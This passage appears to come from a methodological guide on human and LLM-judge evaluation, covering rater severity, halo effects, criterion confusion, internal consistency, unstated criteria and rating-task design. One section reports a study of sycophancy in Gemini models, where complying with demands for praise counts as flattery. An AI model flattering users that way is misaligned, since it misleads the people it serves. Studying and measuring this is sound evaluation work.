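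*Rating the Raters*, by Pratik Sachdeva and Nathan Boudol, applies this model to hateful comments. A higher $\theta_n$ means a more hateful comment, and a severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful. Suppose a comment has $\theta = 1.5$, the item has $\delta = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.1 and the rater's severity is 0.4. The log-odds are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5, so when choosing between these two answers, the rater gives the more hateful one 62% of the time. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.6 has log-odds of 1.5 and gives it 82% of the time. The model attributes the difference to the raters and leaves the comment's score at 1.5.

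As with length, the model includes any effect that all raters share in $\theta$. If swearing adds 0.5 to every rater's log-odds on every item, the model's estimate for this comment will be 2.0 instead of 1.5. If swearing influences only some raters or some items, the analyst can detect it by adding a term for the combination of swearing and those raters or items.

### Ten questions about hateful comments

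Sachdeva and Boudol used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 annotators rated 50,070 social media comments. The rating form has ten items, ranging from the comment's general sentiment to whether it calls for genocide. They fitted a scale to the human answers, then had nine language models rate some of the same comments, so most of their findings on rater behaviour are about language models. The same diagnostics also work for people.

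All nine models were less severe than the median human, meaning they labelled comments as hateful more readily. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, a difference of 1.09, so Llama's odds of giving the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's.

The model also shows whether raters use the steps of a scale as intended. Each threshold should be higher than the one before, because "strongly agree" should require more of what the item measures than "agree" does. When two neighbouring thresholds are in the wrong order, the answer between them is not the most likely one for any comment. The language models' thresholds had no consistent order on the items about dehumanization, violence and genocide. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard agreement statistic, did not reveal this problem on the violence item, where it was 0.758. People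 also had trouble with the genocide item, and the creators of the corpus merged its five answers into two.

Reversing the order of the questions made most of the models more severe, meaning less likely to give the more hateful answer. The effect was significant for the four models with the lowest scores on a general index of capability. Their odds of giving the more hateful answer were divided by between 1.31 and 1.84. Dividing the odds by 1.84 lowers a 50% chance to 35%. The answers evidently depended on what the model had read or answered before, but the estimate averages over all ten items, so it doesn't show which question influenced which.

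Spillover can be hard to recognize, as the ratings of one comment about violent acts against disabled people show. About 88% of both people and language models agreed that it called for violence, but 75% of the people and only 11% of the models said that it called for the deliberate killing of a large group. The people may have let the violence influence their answer about genocide, or the models may have read the question too literally, as Sachdeva and Boudol suggest. Sachdeva and Boudol don't print the comment, so readers can't judge for themselves.

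### Correlations that the model leaves unexplained

The Rasch model assumes that a rater's answers to different items are independent once the four terms are known. A halo effect violates this assumption. If one rater likes an essay more than the others do, her scores on all the criteria will tend to exceed the model's predictions. To check for this, the analyst can subtract the predicted scores from the actual ones and correlate the differences, called residuals, between criteria. This is a better test than correlating the raw scores, because the predictions already account for good essays tending to be good in several ways.

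Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used residuals to compare LLM judges with people. Twelve judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five competencies, and their residuals correlated at 0.26 on average. For trained human raters scoring two sets of English essays, the correlation was between 0 and 0.07 for one set and 0.26 for the other. The judges seemed to show at least as much halo as people, but the two groups scored different essays in different languages.

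Sunkavalli then had LLM judges score the English essays on the human raters' criteria, and fitted one model to the people and judges together.

| Essays | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result reversed, and no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. The humans' halo figures also rose sharply, although their scores had not changed. This is probably because the fit now included many more judges than people, so the estimated quality of each essay mostly reflected the judges' opinions. When people liked an essay more than the judges did, their scores exceeded the predictions on every criterion.

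Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unresolved, and an evaluator should not compare residual correlations from different studies. They can still be useful within one study. When six cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate request, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. But residuals cannot reveal a halo that all raters share, because it is already included in the model's estimate of quality.

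### Refusing and not flattering

Human raters can merge two criteria even when they score each one separately. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) studied sycophancy in Google's Gemini models. Five people gave 236 ratings to 73 responses, scoring sycophancy and refusal on five-point scales. The more a rater thought a response had complied with the request, the more sycophantic they rated it, with a correlation of 0.71. The LLM judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored the two criteria almost independently on the same responses, with a correlation of 0.07.

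The panel was small and not independent, since Keough was one of the raters and three of the others were family members. The raters agreed poorly on how sycophantic a response was, with an average kappa of 0.21, where 0 means chance-level agreement. Some of the correlation may also be legitimate, because many of the prompts demanded praise or agreement, and a model that complies with a demand for praise is flattering the user.

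The judge's correlation of 0.07 also exaggerates the contrast. Keough chose the 73 responses largely because the judge's repeated votes on them had varied, and across all 8,830 responses its correlation was 0.36. Three other LLM judges scored a new sample of 1,200 responses, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.41. The judges seem to separate the criteria more than this panel did, but nobody had people rate the larger sample. Refusal and sycophancy also weren't scored by separate panels, so it is unknown how much of the human correlation is due to spillover.

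The same problem affects one of the paper's main findings about the models. More sycophantic responses received worse scores for truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.40. The judge scored both in a single request, without checking facts against a source, and Keough acknowledges that a halo effect could have produced the correlation.

### LLM judges that confuse criteria

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that LLM judges often failed to keep criteria apart. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, they had GPT-4 damage texts in 18 ways, each meant to lower particular qualities without affecting the others. The table shows how many points GPT-3.5 took off for three of these edits.

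| Edit | Grammar | Fluency | Coherence | Absence of contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Conflicting facts lowered a text's grammar score by almost three points, although its grammar was still correct. Putting sentences in the wrong order hardly affected coherence scores, although it was supposed to damage coherence. GPT-4 was better at penalizing errors that were relevant to a criterion but worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. Giving the judge more detailed definitions or telling it to consider only the criterion in question made little difference.

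Hu and colleagues also recruited 40 annotators to check which criteria each edit affected. When the annotators had detailed definitions, their judgments matched the intended effects 94.4% of the time. But this task is easier than scoring a text without knowing what has changed, so the figure doesn't show that people would avoid the same confusion in an ordinary evaluation.

A year later, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern without planting errors. Four LLM judges compared chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. The study had no human baseline, so some of this overlap may reflect qualities that really do occur together. When the judges scored one criterion at a time, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the chatbots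 did not. Feuer and colleagues infer that scoring everything together had not caused the overlap, but a stable ranking doesn't show whether the criteria became more distinct.

The evidence from 2026 is more favourable to the judges. Sunkavalli found no credible sign that judges show more halo than trained people. In the study of simulated users, which used DeepSeek V4 Pro as its default judge, respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test of discriminant validity on two further datasets. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity did worst, passing roughly 30% to 65% of the tests against other traits. These two are close in meaning, so they are harder to tell apart than grammar and factual consistency. We can't tell from these results how far judges have improved since 2024, because the tasks differ too much.

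Using LLM judges can also make whole benchmarks look alike. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared the results of 56 benchmarks. Whether two benchmarks both used LLM judges was a better predictor of similar results than whether they were meant to measure the same concept. This held when a different model judged four of the benchmarks. The pattern resembles that of the panel whose accuracy scores were closer to its own fluency scores than to another panel's accuracy scores.

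### Internal consistency without validity

Researchers often support a multi-item form by reporting its internal consistency, which is how closely the items agree with one another. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form, for $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\bar r}$$

A high alpha doesn't show that raters scored the items separately. Eight items that correlate at 0.56 on average have an alpha of 0.91, which most researchers would consider excellent, but alpha would reach its maximum of 1 if each rater copied one impression into all eight items.

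Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, tested whether alpha is related to validity. Lin combined 11 open language models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 raters, which assessed depression in 189 recorded interviews. Lin then compared their scores with each participant's answers to a questionnaire on eight symptoms. The measure of validity was the AUC, which here is the probability that a participant who screened positive on the questionnaire received a higher score than one who did not. The AUC ranged from 0.34, which is worse than guessing, to 0.88.

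The raters' median alpha was 0.91. Across raters, alpha was almost uncorrelated with validity (0.02, and −0.06 in a repeat with 86 new interviews), so more consistent raters were no more likely to be right. Lin's explanation is that a model can spread one impression evenly over the symptoms whether that impression is right or wrong.

When Lin compared only raters built from the same model, the median correlation was 0.51, and 0.34 in the repeat. Low consistency may therefore help an evaluator notice a bad prompt for a model she has already chosen, but it won't help her choose the model. Agreement between differently worded prompts was more informative, correlating with validity at 0.71 across raters and 0.67 in the repeat. But when Lin used this agreement to pick a setup for each model, the chosen setup beat a simple default for only 5 of the 11 models.

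Alpha also depends on the texts being scored. If a set contains both excellent and terrible answers, scores on all the criteria will rise and fall together, and even a careless judge will have a high alpha. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticizes Feuer and colleagues for treating alpha as a measure of a judge's capability when it also depends on the samples.

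Lin also checked whether the ratings reflected depression specifically. Only 4% of the raters gave ratings that correlated significantly more strongly with scores on the depression questionnaire than with scores on a post-traumatic stress questionnaire. However, the participants' own scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.84, so even a perfect rater of depression would have given ratings that correlated strongly with both, making a difference hard to detect. Text evaluations have the same limitation when nearly all the fluent answers are also accurate. To find out whether raters can tell fluency from accuracy, an evaluator has to include enough answers that have only one of the two qualities.

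## Deciding whether a factor is an error or part of quality

An experiment can show that bullet points raise ratings by half a point, but whether that half point belongs in the score depends on what the score is for. People who run evaluations tend to take one of three views on this.

### Contamination, presentation and unstated standards

On the strictest view, anything outside the stated criterion contaminates the score, because people rely on a score to measure what its name says. A hospital that picks a chatbot by its accuracy score assumes that the winner makes fewer mistakes. If the winner's lead comes from its confident tone, patients will get worse information than the hospital thinks, even if raters liked the tone. It is also easier to score style separately than to remove it from a score that already includes it. This argument is strong when the criterion is narrow, but it gives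 little guidance when the criterion is "overall quality", which doesn't exclude anything.

Others hold that presentation is part of quality because people have to read the text. A leaflet that doesn't give the correct dose until its ninth sentence is a bad leaflet, and an evaluator who removes the effect of layout is scoring a different text from the one people will read. If readers find that lists help them, a researcher needs a good reason to overrule them. Researchers sometimes have one, because people can prefer things that don't help, like the participants who preferred the computer menu that slowed them down.

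The remaining view is that judges share and apply tacit criteria, standards they can't fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Several editors may agree that a story is lifeless although none of them could write a rule for identifying such stories. Even explicit rules need interpreting. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang et al., 2026) cites research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. If skilled judgment generally works like this, every written criterion is incomplete, and an evaluator who treats the unwritten part as error discards some of the judges' expertise.

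A tacit standard looks just like a shared bias, because in both cases judges agree with one another, respond to something outside the criterion and can't explain why. Unexplained agreement is therefore not enough to show that judges share a tacit standard.

### Programs, rubrics and a model trained on the decisions

Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of what people prefer is missing from written criteria. They assembled 317 million recorded judgments of 2.8 million texts and arranged them into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. One task is to predict which short stories got many upvotes on Reddit, and another is to predict which proposed changes a software project accepted.

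They compared three kinds of predictor. The simplest uses only programs that check fixed properties, such as whether new code passes its tests. The second adds rubrics, which are criteria written in plain words (for a story, that tension keeps readers interested), and a language model scores each text on them. Some criteria came from a collection of 53,413 that people had written for online guides and rules, and language models proposed others. The third is a language model trained directly on the texts and the decisions, without being given criteria.

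The measure is again the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that written criteria recover is

$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{rubrics}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{trained}} - 0.5}$$

For story upvotes, this share is 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%. Spangher and colleagues call the other 43% the articulability gap. The table gives five of their tasks, with shares calculated from the published scores.

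| Task | Programs | Programs and rubrics | Trained model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | .609 | .665 | .792 | 57% |
| Citations of research papers | .695 | .724 | .888 | 58% |
| Software change accepted | .550 | .638 | .692 | 72% |
| Joke upvotes | .634 | .721 | .760 | 85% |
| Mathematics answer accepted by the asker | .591 | .632 | .644 | 92% |

The gap affects which texts rank highest. When the rubrics and the trained model favoured different research papers, the trained model's choice was the highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the rubrics' choice. The trained model also did better on 13 of the 16 tasks that allowed such a comparison.

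Only 28 of the 42 tasks had all the models needed to calculate a gap. Spangher and colleagues report that written criteria recover at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks vary more widely than these figures, as in the software example.

The paper makes conflicting statements about humour. The introduction groups it with fiction and peer review as hard to put into words, while a footnote on the same page says that jokes can be explained. The results support the footnote. Across the five humour tasks with a trained model, rubrics recover between 68% and 96%, with a median of 85%, which puts humour close to coding and mathematics. (One of the five, a hashtag joke contest, drops from 88% to 34% in another of the paper's analyses, but the median would still be 81%.) Humour stands out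 because programs can check so little of it, a median of 30%.

### What the gap may consist of

A trained model can also learn features unrelated to quality. Spangher and colleagues call a variable spurious if it predicts success through the way a text was collected, selected or shown, and they ran several tests to find such variables. In one, they scrambled the words of each text, which destroys comic timing but keeps length, vocabulary and punctuation the same. If a criterion meant to measure timing still predicts success after scrambling, it must be measuring something else. In another, they compared only texts that matched on a suspect property, such as length. Finally, they used a language model to classify whether each remaining variable reflected the quality of the work.

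To check the procedure, Spangher and colleagues added a footnote mark to 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the others, and wrote two criteria that depended on the mark. The statistical tests caught both and flagged none of 112 criteria already classed as genuine. But they caught only 6 of 68 criteria already classed as spurious, and the rest were caught only by the language model's verdict. Most of the screening was therefore a judgment about what quality means in each field. Some of these judgments are easy to accept, such as excluding an answer's position on the page, but others are debatable. For peer review, the list of spurious variables includes unidiomatic English, which some reviewers would call a real fault in a paper. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge this. In their view, no statistic can settle whether length is part of quality, and researchers should record their decision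 so that others can challenge it.

The gap between the trained model and the rubrics looks smaller after correcting for the spurious variables. For story upvotes, subtracting their linear effect lowered the trained model's score from .792 to .737, and the rubrics recover 70% of the lower score instead of 57% of the original. After the same correction, the trained model stayed ahead of the rubrics on only 3 of 13 tasks. The correction is deliberately severe, because it also removes any real quality that correlates with a spurious variable, as when a longer story is better because it has room to develop, so the gap on the other ten tasks remains unresolved.

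Better rubrics would narrow the gap too. When Spangher and colleagues added criteria from other discovery methods, and an allowance for criteria that nobody had yet found, the average gap on 13 tasks fell from 38% to 21%. None of the study's rubrics were written by experts in the fields.

Most of what the rubrics missed in these stories can be described one story at a time, even though nobody has turned it into a general rule. A language model described each story in 60 words without seeing the votes or the criteria, and the researchers trained a new model on the descriptions alone. The new model kept 77% of the advantage that training on the full stories had over the rubrics. Novelty may be one of the things the rubrics missed. Two people who read texts with large gaps often noted clear writing, a twist or a new idea, and a judge who sees one text at a time cannot know whether its idea is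 new.

The data are also very different from those of an ordinary evaluation because they record real decisions, not ratings requested on a stated criterion. An advantage is that nobody was trying to give answers that sounded reasonable. But upvotes and citations also depend on exposure. The time and order in which authors posted their stories predicted upvotes with an AUC of .829, better than the model that used the stories' text. When the researchers compared stories posted at similar points in the order, the gap shrank by about 30%.

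Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge, only that several other explanations fail to account for it. Their results are good evidence that a list of criteria can omit things readers consistently reward, particularly in fiction and peer review, but much weaker evidence that readers are rewarding skill in those cases. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that a factor is an error just because her criterion omits it, or that it is part of quality just because her raters agree on it.

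### Writing down unstated criteria

An evaluator should check whether anyone has written a standard down before concluding that it is tacit. Many criteria go unstated because the person asking thinks they are obvious or doesn't know enough about the task to mention them.

Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues (2025) built *EVALAGENT*, a system that looks for such criteria in expert advice on the web. Given a request for an academic talk about coffee and research productivity, it searches for what a good academic talk contains rather than for information about coffee. It keeps the pages that look expert and relevant, and turns their advice into criteria for this request, such as a focus on big-picture questions. For a fight scene, it found advice to vary the pace and to give the characters a reason to fight.

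Human annotators considered 58% of these criteria obvious from the request, compared with 78% of those from a language model that simply listed criteria. The less obvious criteria were slightly less useful on average, at 2.46 against 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 3. Some didn't suit the task at all, such as one that required charts from a system that could only write text.

Combining both kinds of criteria worked best, covering 74% of the criteria that people had written or approved for the same tasks. Lists of about the same length from the language model alone covered 68–69%. The gain is modest, and a language model decided what counted as a match. Wadhwa and colleagues also point out that the human lists are incomplete, so they can't be used to judge the criteria that only the system found. Someone still has to decide whether each of those criteria belongs.

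An evaluator can use published advice to turn some hidden factors into stated ones. If raters keep favouring talks that open with a question, and guides for speakers recommend it, she can add a strong opening to the criterion and have people rate it. This approach has limits, since Spangher and colleagues' rubrics already drew on thousands of criteria from published advice and still left a gap.

### When an average describes few people

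An average preference for lists can come from groups of raters with opposite preferences. Suppose 60% of raters choose the answer with a list four times out of five, and the other 40% choose it once in five. Lists then win 56% of the time, which looks like a mild general preference, though no rater has one. Whether lists are part of quality therefore depends on the group.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, looked for differences of this kind among 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. They ranked the language models separately for each user and compared each ranking with the one from everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression that turns pairwise choices into one strength score for each language model. Under Bradley–Terry, 57% of users had a correlation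 below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall leaderboard misleads most people about which model suits them.

That may be right, but a low correlation is also what one would expect from so few votes. The users submitted an average of 59 different questions, and the votes were spread over up to 20 models. At one vote per question, a user would see each model about six times. Suppose that all users had identical preferences and that the models' true strengths had a standard deviation of 100 Elo points, or 0.58 in log-odds. Chance would give each estimated strength a standard error of roughly 0.83, and the expected correlation between a user's ranking and the true one would be about

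$$\frac{0.58}{\sqrt{0.58^2 + 0.83^2}} \approx 0.57$$

For a user with only 25 votes, it would be about 0.41, so the observed 0.43 is close to what identical tastes could produce.

The near-zero correlation under Bradley–Terry is harder to interpret. It more likely means that the method failed with so little data than that it is more sensitive to individual preferences, as Gârbacea and colleagues suggest. Both methods used the same votes, and the Elo result shows that those votes contain a good deal of shared preference. If a model wins all of a user's comparisons, for instance, its estimated Bradley–Terry strength has no upper limit. Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

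The researchers also predicted each user's Elo ratings for the models from the topics and style of their questions, with 35% less error than predicting the average for everyone. This suggests that some of the differences between users are real, though they tested the predictor on only 18 users and chose its design using the same 18. Someone who mostly asks about programming may also rank the models differently because a different model is better at programming, not because their taste is unusual.

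The evidence is firmer that raters differ over particular features. In Movva and colleagues' analysis, for example, a minority of raters preferred prose to lists. Spangher and colleagues found that groups can differ as well. When they fitted one set of rubric weights to moderators' decisions in four Reddit communities, the AUC was only .606. With separate weights for each community, it ranged from .696 to .837. Much of what had looked impossible to put into words was disagreement between communities about which stated criteria mattered. An evaluator who finds an unexplained preference should therefore check whether it comes from one group of raters before calling it a tacit standard.

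### A procedure for deciding

Whether a factor is an error depends on what the score is for, so the evaluator should first write down who will use the score, what they will decide with it and whose judgment counts. "Quality of medical answers" is too vague, because a hospital choosing a chatbot for patients and a researcher counting factual errors need different scores for the same answers. If the score is for factual accuracy, the effects of length, layout and tone can usually be classed as errors at this point, because these features don't make a claim true.

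For broader criteria, a researcher can ask whether the factor would still matter to a fully informed reader, who knows which claims are true, how strong the evidence is and whether the cited sources exist. Suppose a patient prefers an answer that firmly promises a quick recovery. If she knew that the evidence was weak, she would probably want the answer to admit it, so her preference for the firm tone depended on a mistake. But a patient who finds a list of warning signs easier to use would still find it easier after learning everything else about the answer. The same test helps with standards that judges can't explain. An editor who admired a story may still admire it after learning that its writer is unknown. If she doesn't, her admiration depended partly on who she thought had written it.

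The evaluator next needs to decide whether the factor makes a text better or only tends to occur in better texts. A list makes a text better if it is the reason readers find the information. Length often only accompanies quality, because complete answers tend to need more words. The experiments with edited texts described earlier can help distinguish these cases. If turning a paragraph into a list with the same facts lets more patients say when to call a doctor, the list itself is useful. If padding an answer helps nobody, the evaluator should have people rate completeness and give no credit for length. She needs to know this before correcting any scores, because a factor that makes texts better is a mediator, and correcting for it would remove part of the quality she wants to measure.

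Finally, she should record the decision, the reason for it and what evidence would change it. She might write, "Lists count towards helpfulness because patients found the warnings faster. Reconsider if lists drop conditions such as 'unless you are pregnant'." Ideally, she should write this before seeing which system benefits, because afterwards she may be tempted to call formatting good communication in her own system but a bias in a rival's.

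The table applies the procedure to a chatbot's answer about whether a patient can take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, and to a short story submitted to a magazine. The medical score is for choosing a system that is safe and useful to patients, and the story score is for choosing what to publish.

| Factor | Medical answer | Short story |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Accompanies quality. Rate whether the important warnings are there, and give no credit for extra words. | Hard to separate from pace. Let judges decide whether the length suits the story, and enforce any word limit separately. |
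| Bullet points | Part of quality if patients find the warnings more easily and no condition gets lost. | Usually a fault, but part of quality in a story told as a list or a log. |
| Confident tone | Part of quality as far as the evidence supports it. Beyond that, an error. | Part of quality if it suits the narrator, who is allowed to be wrong. |
| Citations | Part of quality if the sources exist and support the claims. Their number is not. | Irrelevant, unless invented footnotes are part of the fiction. |

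Confident tone is the clearest example of why one rule can't cover both the medical answer and the story. The tone of a medical answer should match the strength of the evidence, so an expert can say when it is too confident. A story has no such standard, and may depend on a narrator who is confidently mistaken.

The two cases also call for different treatment of preferences the evaluator can't explain. Experts can check most of what matters in a medical answer, so if raters prefer one answer for no identifiable reason, she should suspect a bias until somebody shows that the preference helps patients. With the story, she should expect her list of criteria to be incomplete. She can hide the author's name and ask experienced editors for an overall rating as well as a rating on each criterion. She should then keep the part of the overall rating that the criteria don't explain, unless she can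 trace it to something an informed editor wouldn't accept as a reason.

Reasonable people will still disagree about some factors. Clinicians may want an answer to state every uncertainty, while patients want to know what to do tonight. More ratings won't settle this disagreement, because the two groups want different things from the answer. The evaluator can report a score for each group or state whose standard she used.

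## Designing the rating task to limit hidden factors

Once an evaluator has decided that a factor is an error, it is easiest to deal with before anyone rates a text. She can't stop raters from noticing that an answer is long or confident, but she can design the task so that noticing this affects their scores less. One way to do this is to hide the author's name, as covered earlier. The other choices concern the criterion, the question, the form, the raters and their training.

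### Defining the criterion

If a criterion is vague, raters have to decide for themselves what it covers, and they may include length or polish. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 papers on text generation from 2000 to 2019, which contained 478 evaluations of a single quality. The papers used 204 names for these qualities, which Howcroft and colleagues reduced to 71 distinct criteria after comparing definitions and questions. "Fluency" alone had 15 meanings, including grammar, readability, resemblance to human writing and various combinations. The papers gave no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations and did not give the question that raters answered for 311.

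The figure of 71 is rough, because Howcroft and colleagues often had to guess what a paper had measured. When nine of the researchers separately labelled the criteria in ten papers as a trial, they hardly agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and they revised their guidelines afterwards. But if specialists can't tell from a paper what its fluency scores mean, nobody can safely compare those scores with another paper's.

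Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, use three questions to specify a criterion. Each question has three possible answers, which gives 27 groups of criteria.

- What type of quality is it? With correctness, a text can be fully correct, as when it has no grammatical errors. With goodness, a text can always be better. With a feature, such as humour, more is not always better.
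- Does it concern the form of the text, its content or both?
- Do raters judge the text on its own, against the input that the system received, or against something outside both?

Factual accuracy is the correctness of a text's content, judged against an outside source. Writing down this definition exposes the common design fault of asking raters to judge accuracy without a source. They can then rely only on the text and their own knowledge, so a confident tone or a tidy layout is likely to have more influence on their ratings.

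The classification later grew into QCET, a taxonomy of 111 criteria, which Yang and colleagues used in their survey of papers from 2020 to 2025. They found that people who evaluate summaries now rate factual truth and the absence of omissions more often, and fluency and informativeness less often. That is a move towards criteria that raters can check. Automatic metrics (programs that score text) remain poorly defined. In a sample of 50 papers, only 21–36% of mentions of a metric included the quality it was supposed to measure.

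A good definition takes a few hours and a small pilot to develop. It deals with factors caused by raters misunderstanding the task, but raters can understand a definition and still be swayed, as they were by Hosking and colleagues' mismatched answers.

### Wording the question

Even with a clear criterion, a rating task can suggest an answer. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don’t You Agree?*, describe three ways this could happen. First, the question can favour one answer, as "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" does by presupposing that A is more fluent. Second, the instructions can reveal what the researcher hopes to find, for example if her system ends every sentence with a full stop and she tells raters that full stops are more formal than exclamation marks. Third, the sample texts in the instructions may happen to resemble one system's output, and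 raters may then use that style as their standard.

These are hypothetical examples in an opinion paper, so they don't show how large the effects are in ratings of text. The evidence that Schoch and colleagues cite comes from other fields. In one experiment, people preferred a device they thought the interviewer had developed, even when it was the worse one. In another, answers to one questionnaire item influenced answers to a similar item next to it, so forms that list several criteria together may have the same problem. Readers can rarely check for such problems, because only 8 of the 51 human evaluations that Schoch and colleagues surveyed reported the actual wording.

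An evaluator can easily remedy this by asking "Which sentence is more fluent, or are they equally fluent?", randomizing which system comes first and taking her sample texts from neither system. If she doubts a wording, she can give half the raters an alternative and compare the results. Neutral wording removes only the bias that the question adds, not raters' own preferences, such as a liking for long answers.

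### One form or a separate task for each criterion

Putting several criteria on one form saves money because each rater reads the text only once, but their opinion on one criterion can influence their rating on the next. Giving each criterion its own panel prevents this, but every panel then has to read the full text. The earlier comparison of one panel with two shows how much an evaluator gains from separate panels.

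Using a separate panel of raters for each quality may help only a little. Belz and colleagues cite several evaluations in which scores for apparently very different qualities, such as readability and similarity of meaning, correlated at 0.93 to 0.99. In some of these, raters had assessed the qualities separately, specifically to keep them apart. Separate panels can't remove a real correlation between the qualities or a belief that all raters share.

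A reasonable compromise is to use a separate panel only for the criterion on which the decision depends, and to put the rest on a shared form. Whichever design they choose, evaluators should split any question that covers more than one quality. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 questions that combined two to four criteria. A rater answering such a question has to decide privately how much each criterion counts.

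### Scales or comparisons

Researchers often ask raters to score texts from 1 to 5 and then average the scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, prove that this can put two systems in the wrong order even if raters are honest and consistent, because raters have to round their opinions to whole scores. Suppose a rater can value a text at any number from 0 to 5, and she rounds up to get her score. She values every text from system X at 3.0 and scores it 3. She values half of system Y's texts at 2.1 and scores them 3, and she values the other half at 3.1 and scores them 4. On average she values X more, at 3.0 against 2.6, but Y gets the higher average score, 3.5 against 3.

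With equal steps, rounding can reverse the order only when the true difference is less than a point. Competing systems often differ by less than that, but the order reverses in the example because Y's texts sit just above whole numbers. If both systems' texts are spread evenly over the scale, rounding adds about half a point to each, so the difference between them changes little.

Raters may not see the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, in which case an average rating has no clear meaning. Some raters are also harsher than others. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend using a continuous scale and showing raters examples of the best and worst possible text, so that everyone's scale has the same ends. Such examples are feasible for translation, where an evaluator can supply a correct version, but not for stories, because there are too many ways to write a good one.

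Pairwise comparisons avoid these problems but don't record how large each difference is. If one model's answers are slightly better than another's in 60% of pairs and dangerously wrong in the other 40%, that model wins the comparison, although few people would want to use it.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore propose that raters read several texts from each system and then estimate the probability that one system is the better writer. They tested this with 90 online workers, who read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Based on earlier research, they expected five results: each of the three larger models would beat the next smaller one, and people would beat the smallest model and tie with the largest. The new method produced all five results, while ratings on a 1-to-5 scale produced only two.

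The scores performed better than this suggests. They also favoured the larger model in the two other comparisons between model sizes, though not significantly. The only result in an unexpected direction was that they favoured the largest model over the human writers, and this was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The expectation of a tie was also shaky, because it came from an experiment in which people could not tell who had written a text, and people who cannot identify the author can still prefer one of the texts.

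When raters estimate which system is the better writer, they also rely entirely on a general impression. This suits an evaluator who wants to know what readers prefer and accepts style as part of the answer. It works poorly for measuring accuracy, because raters can base their estimate on tone or length without anyone noticing.

### Who does the rating

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested how much ratings depend on the raters and how much on the task. They used translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition between machine translation systems. Crowd workers and, separately, professional translators scored each segment from 0 to 6. Another group of professionals marked every error under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), which generally deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 25 for a garbled segment.

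The table shows four of the ten sources of English-to-German translations. One was a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could.

| Source | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Free paraphrase by linguists | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
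| Weakest machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

Crowd workers rated the best machine translation above the paraphrase, while both groups of professionals rated it below. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. Literalness is a hidden factor because a free translation can be just as correct. The crowd workers also hardly distinguished between the translations, scoring the best less than half a point above the worst.

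The crowd and the first group of professionals used the same scale, so the task can't explain why they disagreed. Professionals who gave simple scores also ranked the systems in almost the same order as professionals who marked errors. Most of the improvement therefore came from hiring people who could judge a translation, and an evaluator who can make only one change should probably make that one.

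Marking errors may have helped a little more. On the 0–6 scale, the paraphrase lies 69% of the way from the best human translation to the best machine translation. In error points, it lies 52% of the way, so translators who had to mark errors penalized its unusual wording less. But different translators did the two tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

Professionals are expensive, and the work is slow. Freitag and colleagues estimate that ranking translation systems reliably from marked errors takes about 950 rated segments per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English. Expertise also doesn't remove every hidden factor. In MultiPref, experts favoured verbose answers almost as much as non-experts did.

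### Why marking errors helps

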